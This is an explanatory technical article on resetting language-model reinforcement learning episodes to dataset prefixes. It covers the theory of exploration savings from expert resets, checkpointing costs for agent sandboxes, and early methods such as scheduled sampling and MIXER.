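# Resetting to dataset prefixes in reinforcement learning for language models

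## What is a reset to a dataset prefix, and when is it free?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring rule grades the response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. Each attempt ordinarily starts from the prompt alone, but a trainer can also give the model the prompt and the first part of a stored response, and let it continue from there.

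The prefix is the first part of the response, the cut point is the token where the trainer cuts, and the continuation is whatever the model then writes. Starting an attempt from a prefix is called a reset. A dataset prefix is one taken from a stored response, such as one that a person wrote, a labeller preferred, or an earlier model run produced. Resetting to a dataset prefix is useful because it lets the model practise the end of a good response without first having to find the beginning by chance.

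### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning theory describes any task by its states, its actions and the transitions between states. For text, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response:

sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ),  aₜ = yₜ₊₁,  sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ, yₜ₊₁)

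Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the transition as f(s, a) = s|a, where the bar means concatenation. The policy π(a | s) is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. An episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. In the formulation of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), this last token receives the whole score and every earlier token receives zero. The algorithm must work out which tokens were responsible for the score, a problem known as credit assignment.

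*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) identifies two properties that distinguish text generation from tasks such as robot control. Transitions are deterministic and known in advance, and the policy can restart from any state. Both hold because the state is just a string of text. To practice recovering from a stumble, a robot must first stumble in roughly the right way every time. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines a reset for text as feeding the model the prompt and a partial sentence. For robots, it suggests a substitute in which an already trained policy acts for a while, then hands control to the policy in training.

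Suppose a forum post describes a quarrel with a landlord, and a person has summarised it in 20 tokens, counting each word as one: *My landlord kept my whole deposit over a small carpet stain; is it worth taking him to small claims court?* To start an episode from a cut at token 8, the trainer gives the model the post and the first eight tokens of the summary, *My landlord kept my whole deposit over a*. The model might continue *scratch on the floor and I want it back* and stop. The trainer then scores the full 17-token summary, including the human-written prefix, because the scoring rule applies to whole summaries. The other 12 human tokens are not used in this episode.

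In the basic method, the update also excludes the first eight tokens. These are off-policy, meaning that something other than the current model produced them, while the continuation is on-policy. The algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the nine tokens the model chose and of its choice to stop. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reuse your FLOPs* that they mask the prefix because policy-gradient updates on text the model would almost never write are unstable. Even an eight-token prefix can be that unlikely. A model that gave each token a probability of 0.3 would open its summary that way about once in 15,000 attempts.

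### What re-entering a state costs

The model must process the prefix before it can continue it. As a transformer (the standard design for language models) processes each token, every layer computes a key and a value that the layer uses when processing later tokens, and the software stores these in the KV cache. The entries for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model needs only one pass over the prefix for any number of continuations.

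Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, produced the same 24 tokens when continuing from a saved cache as when processing the text afresh. On an Apple laptop chip, processing 255 tokens took 0.67 seconds, and one further step from the stored cache took 0.078 seconds. At 3,774 tokens, the times were 14.7 and 0.30 seconds, a ratio of about 50.

The same timings show why a reset can take less time than an ordinary start. A transformer processes a given text all at once but writes new text one token at a time. At 0.078 seconds a token, writing 255 tokens would take about 20 seconds, while processing them takes 0.67 seconds. Chang, Zhan and colleagues did not use this shortcut. Their code runs generation as usual but, at each position inside the prefix, sets the score of every token except the human's to minus infinity, which forces the model to reproduce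 the prefix. They say that training with resets this way needs the same computation as training without them.

Reusing a cached prefix is more restricted in some newer "hybrid" models, which mix ordinary attention with linear-attention layers that compress earlier tokens into one running state instead of keeping an entry per token. According to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026), the ordinary layers can resume wherever the cached text matches, but the linear ones can resume only at points where the system has saved a copy of the running state. The prefix also adds computation to the weight update. Its tokens carry no loss, but the loss on the continuation depends on their keys and values, so the backward pass has to run through them. *PrefixFlow* (2026) reduces this to one forward and one backward pass over the prefix for a whole group of responses. None of this matters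 much for an eight-token prefix, but it might for one with many thousands of tokens.

### The training methods that resets plug into

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard pipeline in three steps: fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and optimising the language model against the reward model.

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to predict each token of a human response by minimising −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The earlier tokens y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ always come from the human response, which is called teacher forcing. When the model is used, it continues its own text instead, and this mismatch is called exposure bias. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model, π_ref, for the later steps.

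In the second step people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model r assigns each response a number, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two numbers into the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻:

P(y⁺ preferred) = exp r(x, y⁺) / (exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training picks the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. In mathematics and programming, a trainer can often use a verifiable reward instead, where a program checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

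The third step maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the reference model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The reward model was trained only on the kind of text that people compared, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to that kind of text. In the landlord example, suppose the 17-token summary scores 1.3 and the log-ratio summed over the model's own tokens is 6. With β = 0.05, the value that Chang, Zhan and colleagues used for summaries, the episode's total reward is 1.3 − 0.05 × 6 = 1.0.

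Most reinforcement learning for language models uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from any state. A token's advantage is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction, often 20%, there is no incentive to move it further.

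Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses from one starting point, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so before the division the success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards supply no gradient. On hard problems, all the attempts usually fail, so the model spends its computation on attempts that cannot change it. Setlur and colleagues start from this problem.

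How often that happens depends on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries has a pass@512 of about 40%, but only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. Setlur and colleagues call a problem "hard" only if its pass@512 is close to zero.

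Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a different road and drops both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues give its loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Minimising it makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. The model generates nothing during this training, so there is no episode to reset. DPO is relevant here mainly as an alternative to methods that use resets.

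### Where resets stop being free

Everything so far assumes that the state is text, which isn't true for an agent that edits files or clicks through websites. As Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*, an agent in early text tasks could backtrack by truncating its history, but erasing the record of a command that deleted a file does not bring the file back. A proper reset must restore the files and the memory of running programs together, or a program may go on using files that no longer exist. On software-repair tasks, they measured about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore a state with two existing systems, and 14.2 seconds when copying the files back and repeating the earlier actions. DeltaBox stores only what changed between steps and needs about 2 milliseconds. Speed matters because, as *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out, an agent that must relaunch its tools at every backtrack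 either explores fewer alternatives or uses a lot of time and memory.

Engineering has made resets much more practical for agents in a closed sandbox. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a training algorithm around sandboxes that can be resumed from any intermediate state. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the disk and the conversation after every turn of a coding agent, then branches new attempts from the saved points. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 84.3% of one hard set of software tasks, compared with 74.5% after ordinary GRPO, and each training step took 2.3 hours instead of 3.8.

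That result can't be credited to the resets alone, because when both first attempts at a task fail, SPROUT also uses feedback from the tests to write a corrective first move for each branch. In a separate trial without any training, another model solved 85.8% of tasks with such hints, 49.6% when it resumed from the chosen checkpoint without hints, and 42.5% with a single attempt from the start. The checkpoints came from the agent's own failed runs, though, and a prefix from a failed run may already contain the mistake.

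Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) come closer to a true expert reset in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*. They trained an agent that operates phone and computer interfaces, starting it from checkpoints along the successful runs of stronger models. Restoring a checkpoint took about 3 seconds, compared with 11 to 16 seconds for replaying ten steps. Training needed 56 to 61% fewer interactions than ordinary GRPO, and the agent did better on new tasks started from scratch (57.9% against 45.8% on one benchmark and 50.2% against 47.7% on the other). Some of these gains must come from the rest of the method, which also rewards the agent for matching the expert's next action.

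Resets are harder when the environment interacts with the outside world, because restoring a checkpoint cannot undo external effects such as a sent email. Chai and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee identical behaviour after a restore when external services or asynchronous events are involved. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that "environment checkpointing is not a free operation" and limits its guarantees to sandboxes that block writes to anything outside.

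Conversations with live users can be only partly reset. A stored conversation is text, so a trainer can cut it anywhere and have the model write the next reply, as easily as in the landlord example. But if the reward depends on how the person responds over the following turns, someone has to supply those turns, and the trainer can't restore the original person's mood and knowledge at that point. A simulated user can supply the turns, but the model may then learn to please the simulator.

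The last case involves reasoning models, which write a long stretch of working, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. The model's state halfway through an answer includes all that working, but a human demonstration normally records only the finished answer. Cutting the human text therefore produces half an answer with no working before it, a state the model would never reach in use. Setlur and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their prefixes mainly from the model's own successful attempts, including the working. This is not free either. Re-entering a state takes little compute once the trace exists, but a problem that the model solves with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to yield one correct trace, so a one-in-a-thousand problem takes an average of a thousand attempts before the first reset.

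For ordinary text, a trainer can start the model in an expert's states by processing a few tokens. Theorists have proved that such starts can reduce an exponentially long search to a polynomial one. Do they reduce the search needed in training when the reward is itself learned from human preferences or demonstrations? And does what the model learns after a human-written opening carry over when it has only the prompt?

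## How much exploration does the theory say expert resets save?

A toy problem shows how large the saving can be. In it, a lock has two buttons and opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't, with no feedback before the last press.

A learner that presses at random has a 1/2 chance of being right each time, so it opens the lock with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Never repeating a failed sequence would halve that number. Either way, each extra press in the sequence doubles the average number of episodes needed.

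Now suppose an expert has opened the lock once and the trainer can reset it to any state along the way. The learner can then work backwards:

1. The trainer resets the lock to its state after the expert's first 19 presses. One press remains, and a random press opens the lock half the time, so the learner needs two episodes on average. It remembers the press that worked.
2. The trainer resets to the state after 18 presses. The learner guesses press 19 and uses what it remembers for press 20. It again succeeds half the time, which means two more episodes.
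3. The trainer moves the cut back by one press and repeats. In the final stage the lock starts untouched, and the learner guesses the first press and already knows the other 19.

Twenty stages of two episodes each make 40 episodes, which lengthen from one press in the first stage to 20 in the last. The learner therefore makes about 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 presses in total, while random search needs about 21 million.

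The order of the stages matters too, because a learner that starts halfway without knowing any of the last ten presses needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes on average to open the lock once. If it starts just before the last press and works backwards, it has only one unknown press to find at each stage.

### Two algorithms that use a good policy's states

The backward procedure is an old one. Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, assume that the learner has a "baseline distribution", a rough indication of how often a good policy visits each state. Write νₜ for that distribution at step t, r for the reward, s′ for the state that follows s, and T for the last step. The algorithm first picks a policy for the last step, then one for the step before it, and so on:

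π_T = argmax E[ r(s, π(s)) ],  with s drawn from ν_T

π_T₋₁ = argmax E[ r(s, π(s)) + r(s′, π_T(s′)) ],  with s drawn from ν_T₋₁

Each stage chooses a single action without changing the later policies, so it is a classification problem that requires no long search. The output is a separate policy for every step, which for text would mean a separate model for every token position.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, keep one policy and improve it slowly. Their motivating example is a chain of states with the goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions move the learner left and one moves it right. With 50 states, a learner that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then its estimate of the policy gradient is zero. They point out that this estimate is quite accurate in size, since the true gradient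 is tiny, but it gives no direction to move in. GRPO has the same problem when every attempt in a group fails.

Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, begins episodes from a "restart distribution" that reaches states the learner would rarely find alone. It also changes the policy only a little at a time:

π_new = (1 − α) π + α π′

Here π′ is a policy that usually picks better actions than π. Switching to π′ completely could make things worse, because its mistakes might lead to states where it does badly. A small α avoids this. Let A be the policy advantage, the average gain from taking one action from π′ and then going back to π. If the largest possible reward is R, a suitable α guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R). With R = 1 and A = 0.1, every update adds at least 0.00125, so there can be at most 800 such updates before the score reaches its maximum of 1. This calculation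 doesn't involve the number of states. Chang and colleagues note that PPO's small updates follow the same principle.

That improvement is in the score from the restart distribution, though, and users start the model from the bare prompt. What connects the two is coverage, meaning how much probability the restart distribution gives to the states that a good policy visits. Chang and colleagues restate Kakade and Langford's guarantee for text, in a version where half of the starts come from a guide policy's partial responses:

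V(π) ≥ V(π\*) − O( H² × maxₛ [ d\*(s) / d_g(s) ] × ε )

V is the expected reward from the prompt, π\* is the best policy and H is the number of steps. The ratio compares how often the best policy and the guide visit a state s, and the formula takes the worst case over all states. The last term, ε, is the average gain still available from changing one action. The guarantee therefore applies to a learner whose training has nearly stalled, and it limits how bad the learner's policy can be at that point.

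In the lock, resetting to the expert's own states makes the coverage ratio about 1. With H = 20, H² is 400, so coming within 0.1 of the best policy requires an ε of about 0.00025, leaving out constants. If the resets come from a random presser instead, the state after 19 correct presses has a ratio of 2¹⁹, or 524,288, and ε has to fall below a billionth. Random resets therefore don't remove the exponential difficulty of the search, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with H. If the guide never visits a state that the best policy needs, the ratio is infinite and the theory guarantees nothing.

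Both algorithms therefore make a strong assumption, which *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an annotated list of such results, states as "given an oracle to the optimal state distribution". Stored human responses are one approximation to that oracle. Chang and colleagues used another, partial responses sampled from the supervised fine-tuned model. They expected that model to pass through most of the same states as the best policy, but not necessarily to be as good.

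### When the learner must also work out the reward

So far the learner could see its reward. In inverse reinforcement learning it sees only an expert's demonstrations and has to infer a reward that explains them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a game between the learner and a reward player:

min over π, max over f:  J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

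J(π, f) is the total reward that policy π earns under the reward function f, and π_E is the expert. The reward player looks for a reward function under which the expert earns more than the learner, and the learner then tries to close the gap. Standard methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, with a reward that keeps changing.

Swamy and colleagues prove that this can take a number of interactions of order |A|^T, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps (H above). Their proof uses a tree in which every node has |A| branches and the expert always takes the leftmost one. Each candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so the learner has to visit all |A|^T leaves to find the rewarded one. This is the same problem as the lock, except that the reward player can move the winning sequence between rounds.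 Even getting within half of the best possible value takes this many interactions.

Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary algorithm with the demonstrations stored in its memory would still have to try every other path in the tree to discover that none of them gives a reward. In their experiments on simulated robots, however, storing the demonstrations made learning much faster.

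With expert resets, the cost becomes polynomial. Swamy and colleagues adapt policy search by dynamic programming so that each backward stage also plays the reward game. In a stage, the learner starts from an expert state, takes one action at random, and follows the policies it has already learned to the end. One stage needs at most this many interactions, up to a constant:

log(|Π||F| / δ) × T³ |A|² / ε²

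Π and F are the sets of candidate policies and rewards, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and ε is the error the stage may leave. A random action matches the one a given policy would have chosen once in |A| tries on average, so the algorithm multiplies the matching results by |A|. A total reward can be as large as T, so the quantity being averaged can be as large as T|A|. The number of episodes needed to estimate an average to within ε grows with the square of that range, as T²|A|²/ε². Each episode lasts up to T steps, which adds the third factor of T. There are T stages, so the full run takes T times as many steps as one stage.

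### The price is a larger error

The guarantee on the final policy is fairly weak. If the average error per stage is ε, the learner can end up as much as εT² worse than the expert. Swamy and colleagues prove that this limit is tight, using an example in which one early mistake is permanent. If T = 20 and the learner makes the mistake at the first step in 10% of episodes, losing a point at all 20 steps when it does, it loses 2 points per episode on average. The other 19 stages contain no error, so the average error per stage is only 0.1/20 = 0.005, and the limit is 0.005 × 20² = 2, the same as the average loss.

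Expert resets are part of the reason the worst-case loss can grow with T². If the trainer spreads them evenly along the expert's path, only one episode in 20 starts where the mistake happens. In ordinary training, the learner reaches the mistake in every episode, and the worst-case loss grows with T. This is why Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes expert resets with ordinary starts.

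The T² factor also makes the saving smaller on short problems. With two actions, as in the lock, a final gap below half a point requires ε to be 0.5/T². The bound for the whole run is then about 16T⁸ interactions, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. At 20 steps that is 4 × 10¹¹, far more than the million or so leaves of the tree. The number of leaves exceeds the bound only from about 49 steps. At 100 steps, the tree has about 10³⁰ leaves and the bound is about 10¹⁷ interactions. An easy problem like the lock can take far less, at 40 episodes, because the bound must hold for the worst noisy problem that fits its assumptions. Still, a polynomial bound can be too large for someone who can run only a fixed number of interactions.

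Practising after a reset can work better than copying the expert's actions because it lets the learner take its own weaknesses into account, and demonstrations contain no information about those. Copying would solve the lock without any episodes, and its worst-case error also grows with T², so neither the lock nor the bound shows this advantage. Swamy and colleagues illustrate it with a corridor of three rows, in which the learner earns a point for each step it spends in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 mistakenly moves down 10% of the time. A learner that copies the expert goes straight at step 1 and loses 1.9 points on average over 20 steps. A learner that practises from the expert's starting state finds that moving up first is safer, because a later slip only takes it back to the middle row, so it loses no points.

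### Why matching the expert is enough

Policy search from expert states competes only with policies that visit roughly the same states as the expert, but the best policy for an invented reward might visit entirely different ones. Suppose that in one round the reward player assigns one point to the expert's leaf and two to a leaf nobody has visited. The learner would have to search the tree to find the two points, so the question is whether it can ignore them.

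The learner only has to keep up with the expert in each round, because the aim is to do as well as the expert under the true reward. Over many rounds, the reward player's choices reveal how far the learner falls short of the expert nearly as well as any single fixed reward would have. So if the learner stays within a small margin of the expert in every round, its average policy is within about that margin under every candidate reward, including the true one. Swamy and colleagues call keeping up with the expert in this way an expert-competitive response, and they acknowledge in a footnote that an earlier draft reached the opposite conclusion. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the standard method as inefficient because its learner competes against all policies, when it needs to compete only against those that resemble the expert.

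This argument suits learning from demonstrations, but it suits preference training less well because the trainer usually hopes for responses better than the stored ones. The conservative policy iteration guarantee can cover such improvement because it compares the learner with the best policy, but only if the resets cover the states the best policy visits.

### A language model is not a random searcher

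With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, |A|² is 10¹⁰. For a 20-token summary and ε = 0.1, one stage of the expert-reset method would require around 8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The lower bound for the standard method is 10¹⁰⁰, so resets need far less exploration in theory, but both methods are impractical at this scale.

The |A|² comes from choosing the token at the cut uniformly at random. In real training, the model samples that token, and it already gives almost all its probability to a few sensible options. Resets therefore need far fewer attempts than the bound suggests. Ordinary training also needs fewer, and the reduction is often larger. If a pretrained model gives the right token a probability of 95% at each of 20 steps, it writes the whole sequence correctly 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and needs about three attempts on average. Working backwards with resets would take at least one attempt per stage,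 or about 21 in all.

The next table repeats the lock calculation for several models. It assumes that only one sequence is correct and that the learner makes no errors on tokens it has already learned.

| Chance of the right token at each step | Length in tokens | Average attempts from the prompt | Average attempts working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.8 | 21 |
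| 95% | 200 | 28,500 | 211 |
| 99% | 200 | 7.5 | 202 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 540 million | 2,020 |

So with a good model, the exponential growth starts later but still happens. The table exaggerates the difficulty of most writing, because a forum post has many acceptable summaries and the model needs to find only one. The table may also mislead about hard problems, because their difficulty is rarely spread evenly. A proof might consist of routine steps and one idea that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing. Resetting to a prefix then removes nearly all of the search if the prefix includes that idea, but almost none if the prefix stops just before it.

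Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn the quality of the starting model into a number. For a prompt x and a response y, their coverage coefficient is

C_cov = max π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π\* is the best policy under the reward with its KL penalty. It is roughly how many responses someone must sample from the reference model before a good one turns up by chance. If π\* always writes the one correct sequence, the coefficient is 2.8 in the second row of the table and 1,048,576 in the first.

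Foster and colleagues study models whose training adjusts only a linear function of fixed features, much like retraining the last layer of a network. In the worst case, an algorithm that can access such a model only by sampling from it must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order C_cov, up to caps set by the KL penalty and the number of features. The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. Earlier work had already shown that an algorithm can learn from few reward labels even when coverage is poor, and this result shows that it still can't avoid the computation. Using more computation to keep the number of labels low might still be a good trade if the labels come from people.

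### What resets can do without an expert

The same work also contains a much more hopeful result about resets. Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient, which compares the two policies one token at a time and takes the worst case over all prefixes. For a model with a 50% chance of the right token, this coefficient is 2, while C_cov for the whole sequence is 2²⁰. They give an algorithm that works backwards through the response, as policy search by dynamic programming does, and restarts from a small set of informative prefixes that the model can generate itself. Its computation grows polynomially with the token-level coefficient and doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, so the 10¹⁰ no longer applies.

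This result can't hold for the lock, even though a random presser there also has a token-level coefficient of 2. The theorem requires the best policy to have the same token-by-token linear form as the trained model, so that rewards on some responses provide information about others. The lock provides no such information, so it can't satisfy the condition with any reasonably small set of features. The paper presents the condition as fairly minimal but describes the theorem as a proof of concept.

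In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) study the general question of what a learner gains if it can return to any state it has already visited. One gain is statistical, because the learner can repeat an action from the same state many times and average the outcomes to get a clean estimate of the action's value. As a result, their algorithm SimGolf needs only a set of candidate value functions that includes the optimal one, whereas earlier methods needed much stronger assumptions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this is impossible without resets.

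That gain largely vanishes for text, where transitions are deterministic and there is no randomness in the next state to average over. The idea behind the second algorithm, RVFS, carries over better. RVFS keeps a set of informative states, returns to them to check whether its value estimates still hold, and refits the estimates when they don't. It is also much more practical to compute than SimGolf. However, its sample complexity bound grows with H²³/ε¹³, and at a horizon of only H = 20, H²³ is already about 8 × 10²⁹.

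Both guarantees also depend on how many different states the available policies can reach. In some problems that number is small because many states are interchangeable. If every string of tokens counts as a separate state, it is as large as the number of strings, which for the lock is again 2²⁰. In the lock, at least, the whole saving comes from resetting to the expert's states. Resetting to its own failed attempts doesn't help the learner, because it can't tell a good half-sequence from a bad one.

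### When an expert reset should save anything

Resets can save a lot of exploration only if the model rarely succeeds from the bare prompt. If it already succeeds in one attempt out of three, a perfect prefix can cut the average number of attempts needed for a success by a factor of three at most. At one in a million, the limit is a factor of a million. A trainer can estimate the success rate before starting by sampling from the prompt and counting successes.

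The theory requires good coverage, but the formal condition is almost impossible to satisfy for text. A dataset typically holds one or a few responses per prompt and omits most of the good ones. If the best policy ever writes a response that isn't in the dataset, the worst-case coverage ratio is infinite. A trainer can reasonably hope that good endings are reachable from the stored prefixes, and that the model can perform comparably to the people who wrote them. DR-PO's theorem for preference training and PrefixRL's for hard problems are attempts to get useful guarantees from such data.

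After the reset, the reward has to be higher for better continuations than for worse ones. The lock meets this requirement perfectly, because a single press determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. When the reset point is late in an easy answer, every continuation may succeed, which leaves GRPO without a gradient. A learned reward model adds another risk, because it scores text that a person began and the language model finished, and its training data may not have included such mixtures.

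Finally, the learner has to succeed from the true start state. The backward procedure ensures this by ending with practice from that state. If the trainer stops when five presses are still unknown, the learner opens the lock from the start only once in 32 attempts on average, even if it makes no mistakes from press six onwards. If the learner stores a separate table entry for every state, practice after the prefix doesn't change its behavior within the prefix. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so practice on endings could also improve or damage its openings, and none of these theorems predicts which.

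## How did early text-generation training combine human prefixes with reinforcement learning?

In 2015 most text generators were recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Researchers trained these networks by teacher forcing, which caused exposure bias. Two methods proposed that year were meant to fix this by feeding the network some of its own words during training while still using human text to guide it.

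### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, changed only the network's input. Before each prediction, the network receives the previous human word with probability ε, and otherwise its own prediction of that word. The target is always the next word of the human text, and there is no reward.

The value of ε starts near 1, because an untrained network produces gibberish, and falls as training goes on. For captions and parsing they used

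ε = k / (k + exp(i/k))

where i counts the training updates and k sets the pace. With k = 1,000, ε stays above 0.99 for about 2,300 updates and passes one half at about 6,900.

Scheduled sampling raised the CIDEr score on image captions, which measures overlap with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1. Replacing human words with random ones gave 90.9, so noise may explain about half of the gain. A network that received only its own words scored 49.7, and choosing between human words and the network's own once per caption instead of once per word was about as bad. Scheduled sampling also raised accuracy at parsing sentences from 86.5 to 88.1 and cut the error rate in speech recognition from 46.0% to as low as 34.5%. Bengio and colleagues used it in the entry that won a major captioning contest that year.

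A fixed target may not fit the words the network has already produced. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far produced "I took a walk". The target is still the next word in the human sentence, "walk", so the network learns to write it twice.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that unlimited data would not cure the problem. Take texts of two words, x₁ and x₂. Write P for the distribution of human text, Q for the model, and KL for a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the target one, which is zero when they match. The loss on the second word is then

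ε KL( P(x₂ | x₁) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁) ) + (1 − ε) KL( P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁) )

averaged over human first words in the left-hand term and the model's first words in the right-hand one. The right-hand term contains P(x₂), the overall frequency of second words, because the model never saw the human first word that went with the target.

Suppose half of the training texts read "New York" and half "Los Angeles". At ε = 0.5, the model with the lowest loss follows "New" with "York" 75% of the time and "Angeles" 25%. As ε approaches zero, the split becomes even and the model ignores the first word. Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a network to track its position in the sentence and ignore the sentence's content. Bengio and colleagues had suspected something similar in their speech experiment, where the network that received only its own predictions seemed to ignore them and rely on the sound.

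The bias should be harmless when the input determines the output. A sentence nearly always has one correct parse tree, so a network that has the sentence learns little about the next symbol from the earlier human ones. An image has many valid captions, so the bias should matter more there, yet the method won its contest in captioning. Huszár guessed that training had stopped well short of the flawed optimum. A cautious schedule also limits the damage. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) never let the share of the model's own words exceed 25%, which would produce at most 12.5% wrong pairs in the two-city example.

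A better repair is to choose targets that fit what the network has written. DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm, asks an expert for the right action in every state the learner visits. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) explains that a "dynamic oracle" can supply this action for a parser, even after the parser has made a mistake. Ranzato and colleagues considered such an oracle generally intractable for text, but a strong language model can now take its place. In on-policy distillation, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces partly to scheduled sampling, a student model writes a response and a teacher model provides targets for the prefixes the student visits. Scheduled sampling is also still used, for example in the speech model *AURAL* (2026) and in *SMORE* (2026), which simulates physical systems.

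### MIXER moves the cut from the end to the start

Scheduled sampling still trained the network one word at a time, while researchers judged finished texts with overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human reference. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs occur in the output. Neither gives a usable gradient, so Ranzato and colleagues turned to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm that PPO and GRPO refine. The network writes a complete text and receives a score r, and the update for each word follows

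(r − b) ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The baseline b is an estimate of the usual score, so words from better-than-usual texts become more likely.

An untrained network almost never gets a score it can learn from. The headline task had a vocabulary of 6,828 words and headlines of about ten words, which allows some 10³⁸ different headlines. A headline of ten random words would share even one word pair with the human version only about once in 580,000 attempts, so ROUGE-2 is almost always zero and the network learns nothing from the update. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. Adding cross-entropy, the ordinary loss on human text, wasn't enough to get training started either.

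Their solution was MIXER, short for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce:

1. Train the network on human text with cross-entropy for 20 epochs, or passes through the data (25 for translation). In one of their datasets this narrowed the choice at each step from about 10,000 words to the equivalent of 50.
2. Cut each human text two words before the end (three for translation). Apply cross-entropy to the words before the cut, let the network write the rest, and apply REINFORCE to what it wrote. Do this for five epochs.
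3. Move the cut earlier by the same number of words and train for another five epochs.
4. Repeat until the network writes the whole text and only REINFORCE remains.

With the 20-word landlord summary, the network would receive 18 human words in the first mixed stage and 16 in the next. For captions of up to 15 words, the schedule takes about eight stages, or 40 epochs. The cut between human and generated words moves backwards, as in policy search by dynamic programming, but one network handles every position and keeps changing. By the end of training, the network generates the full text from the prompt alone, as the theory requires.

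Ranzato and colleagues compared the methods on news headlines, subtitles of talks in German and English, and image captions. In each case, the network generated its most likely word at every step.

| Task and score | Cross-entropy | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

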